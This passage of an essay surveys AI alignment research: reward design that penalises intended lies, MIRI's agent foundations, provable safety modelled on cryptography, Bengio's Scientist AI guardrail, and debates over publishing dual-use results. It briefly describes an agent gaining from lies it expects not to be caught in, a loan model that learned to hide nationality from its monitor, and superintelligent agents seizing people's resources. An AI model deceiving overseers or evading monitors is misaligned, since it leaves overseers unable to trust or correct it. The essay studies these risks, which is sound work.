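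A map of a brain's wiring is only a start, since researchers have long had the complete wiring of a tiny roundworm and still find it hard to simulate the animal from it. An engineer at a Princeton laboratory that mapped a fruit fly's brain told Byrnes that mapping a whole mouse brain might take roughly another decade, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

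In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for a new field to study which rewards would make an agent care about people. He complains that a 300-page RL textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can transform the agent. For example, reversing AlphaZero's reward would make the same algorithm very good at losing.

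Almost all the rewards that RL researchers use depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. Suppose an agent gains 5 from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If the probability of getting caught is p, the lie is worth 5 − 10p on average, so the agent gains on average from lying whenever p is below 50%. The designers meant to penalise every lie, but this reward penalises only the lies that people catch. If the designers could instead detect the intention to lie and subtract 10 every time, each lie would be worth −5, however well the agent hid it from people.

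Byrnes thinks human sympathy works in this second way. Most people wouldn't press a button that secretly hurt a stranger, because thinking about the stranger's pain is unpleasant. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that innate detectors in the brain respond to faces, voices and touch, and that a learned predictor picks up which thoughts go with those signals and later responds to the same thoughts when nobody is there. The predictor learns only while another person is present. If it also learned when nobody was there, it would stop responding to thoughts of distant friends, because no face or voice accompanies them, and sympathy for those friends would fade. Pride may work similarly, since imagining a friend's admiration brings a small immediate reward, even if the friend never finds out.

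An artificial version would need a reliable way to read the agent's thoughts. Training would also favour any way of planning a lie that the detector missed, much as the loan model in the MONA experiments learned to hide nationality from its monitor. Continual learning would make detection harder, because the detector would have to track the agent's changing concepts.

Byrnes's reason for optimism is that some people turn out wise and kind, so at least one kind of reward system can produce such minds. He isn't hoping for a mathematical guarantee, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he says that both of his general plans have "severe issues". One is to plant a desire in the agent directly, such as a desire to obey the law, but he doubts that it would survive years of continual learning. The other is to base the reward on human social instincts, but he fears that these keep people decent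 only while they live among others who think at the same speed and have similar power. So far he has hypotheses about the brain and a clearer account of the problem, but no reward function that he trusts. For 2026, he planned to make progress on either finding one or proving that none exists.

### Understanding minds before building them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent years looking for more abstract principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

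MIRI's later research, called agent foundations, was about agents that are part of their world, smaller than it, and able to reason about themselves. Sutton's big world also contains such agents, but MIRI studied them because it feared them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) warned that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have a reason to take the resources people use.

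In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained the purpose of MIRI's research with Yudkowsky's analogy of people who try to reach the Moon before they have calculus or Newton's mechanics. They might build a powerful rocket, but they couldn't aim it. MIRI wanted to develop the missing concepts, which Soares called doing "deconfusion", and didn't expect this work to lead directly to a method for building a safe AI.

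Logical induction, one of its best-known results, is an example of this kind of progress. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real agent does. Someone without a computer might reasonably say there is a 10% chance that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7, although the digit is fixed. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Soares described it as an interesting hint about how an AI might reason about mathematics.

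Soares also explained why this work had a deadline. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding of how they work, so developers could also reach powerful AI by trial and error, without understanding it. In that case, theorists would have to finish before the developers did.

Soares wrote in 2020 that a more engineering-heavy effort, which MIRI began in 2017, had "largely failed". In January 2024, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made policy its first priority. By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

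This is stronger evidence about how quickly such work goes than about whether it can succeed. One reader of the January announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and noted that Einstein's breakthroughs came suddenly. A MIRI employee has since defended the agent foundations team, saying that many of its ideas became basic to how researchers discuss agency. MIRI made its decision before AI systems could prove major theorems, and such systems might now speed up theoretical work on alignment. They speed up capabilities research too, so they don't necessarily improve the theorists' chances of finishing first.

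### The example of cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hopes that theorists can still move quickly enough with AI's help. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI wants AI to be "safe by design", meaning that designers state a safety property in advance and then find a mechanism that provably has it.

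Cryptography is a model for this kind of research. For centuries, people invented codes and other people broke them. In 1982, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a precise definition of security, which cryptographers often describe as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, and guesses which it is. The code is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Designers could then prove that anyone able to win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing can't do. A similar proof would be especially valuable against an AI that is more inventive than its testers.

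Cryptographers also know how a weak party can check a stronger one that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him whether she did. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and he would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince her of a difference that she can't see. People might hope to check a superintelligence in a similar way, and RESI names verification as a possible topic.

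The method works because "these balls have different colours" is a precise claim. "This plan will not harm anyone" is much harder to make precise. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a commenter with experience of provable security in cryptography asked how anyone could define whether an AI had "subverted" a person or a robot. The commenter also worried that someone would prove a design safe and later find a mistake in the proof. Computers can now check proofs very reliably, but they can't check whether the theorem describes what people care about.

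RESI acknowledges part of this difficulty. It counts proofs that some guarantee is impossible as progress, and it plans to study whether guarantees still hold when designers combine separate mechanisms, tools and people into one system. In September 2026, it had not yet settled the topics of its working groups, so its case rests on its founders' contributions to cryptography.

### A scientist with no goals

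Yoshua Bengio's approach is to build AI without goals. His non-profit, LawZero, says that leading companies train AI in ways that produce misaligned behaviour they can't reliably control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for what it observes, and the other would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. AIXI also weighs possible worlds, but it then acts to maximise its reward, whereas Scientist AI would make predictions without acting on them.

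It could serve as a guardrail for an agent that does have goals. Suppose the household robot wants to mix two cleaning products. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance of toxic fumes. Another, with a probability of 10%, gives a 40% chance. The overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.041, or about 4%

If the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1%, it stops the robot. A system that relied only on its leading theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and let the robot go ahead.

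Bengio and colleagues hope for a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they derived such limits under certain assumptions and tested the resulting guardrails on a simulated slot machine that could explode. Using these limits would require someone to define harm. The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is among those the system considers. If the big world hypothesis is right, this will never be strictly true outside a toy problem, and we would need some other reason to trust the system's estimates.

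Even a perfect predictor could be dangerous if misused. A user could ask it how to design a virus. A user could also ask which actions would most probably achieve some goal, then carry them out or connect the predictor to a program that did so automatically.

### Nielsen's dual-use argument

Nielsen (2025) starts from the virus question in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental issue is how much destructive power AI gives to whoever or whatever controls it, rather than whether AI escapes human control. He thinks there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity, and that superintelligence might find it centuries early. One company's AI may refuse to help, but militaries, criminals or idealists will build or modify others that don't. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available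 model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

Nielsen claims that a deep understanding of reality is always dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

Nielsen argues that safety research can also raise the risk. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a way to align AI. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects this to happen again, because better alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments. He believes that many people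 who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Christiano's method is good evidence that safety research can speed up AI, but it doesn't show by how much. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their chatbots polite, so someone else might have found a similar method soon afterwards. Nielsen also gives an example of scientists steering research away from a danger. They had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which might evade immune systems. Many of them realised the danger before they had worked out how to make the bacteria, so they published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work.

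Too little understanding can also be dangerous. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes a 1954 American test in which a bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 and spread radioactive fallout over more than a thousand people. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They knew enough physics to build the bomb but not enough to predict what it would do. MIRI feared that AI developers would end up in the same position.

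### Does the order of discoveries matter?

Nielsen supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about which discoveries are protective.

If the aim is to have a safe reward function before a dangerously powerful learning algorithm, publishing a result helps when it speeds up work on safety more than work on capability. Suppose the algorithm is 10 years away and the reward function is 12 years away. If the result brings the reward function 4 years closer and the algorithm 1 year closer, they arrive in 8 and 9 years, and the safe reward comes first. If it instead brings the algorithm 4 years closer and the reward function 1 year closer, they arrive in 6 and 11 years, and people face 5 years of powerful agents without a safe reward. Even in the first case, governments have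 a year less to prepare, and the result does nothing to stop people from using a well-behaved agent's discoveries to do harm.

Research on drives doesn't always pass this test. Work on curiosity would probably fail, because Byrnes thinks a capable agent needs curiosity to get started. Sutton also hopes to reward agents for their own learning progress, so a good theory of curiosity would help him directly. Work on compassion looks much safer to publish, since an agent can become capable without compassion. This work also has to be public to be of much use, because nobody knows who will build the first powerful agent, and Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to build one.

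Work on compassion can also be used for harm. Reversing the sign of a reward for people's welfare makes it a reward for their suffering, just as reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make it a reward for losing. A more likely danger is that developers will build stronger agents because a reward function seems to work in weak ones. Christiano's method may have had a similar effect.

Publishing a result is easier to defend when it exposes a weakness. The researchers who beat KataGo gave every developer of Go programs a flaw to test for, without showing anyone how to build a superhuman program. Proofs that a certain safeguard can't work are similar. Publishing a better learning rule is much harder to defend, because every developer can use it immediately and it does nothing by itself to make their agents' goals safer.

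### What researchers publish and withhold

Neither of the programme's organisations, Openmind and Oak Lab, has a stated policy of withholding learning algorithms because they might be dangerous. Openmind shares its findings freely, while Oak Lab plans to patent some of its ideas for commercial reasons. Sutton told Yicai that the patents offer short-term protection and that no technical secret lasts forever.

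Safety researchers differ in what they are willing to work on and share. Byrnes publishes his ideas about reward, but has declined to join efforts to reverse-engineer the cortex until there is a better plan for what to do if they succeed. RESI promises to collaborate openly and share ideas early. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal policy for handling information that might bring powerful AI closer.

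MIRI went furthest towards secrecy. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, because it feared that open publication could help someone build an uncontrolled superintelligence, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Even before this policy, Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled, MIRI tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering.

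Because MIRI kept the technical details of the research it began in 2017 secret, outsiders could neither check why it failed nor build on the parts that worked. The secrecy also couldn't slow down anyone else, and the large language models that led MIRI to change course came from companies that didn't need its results.
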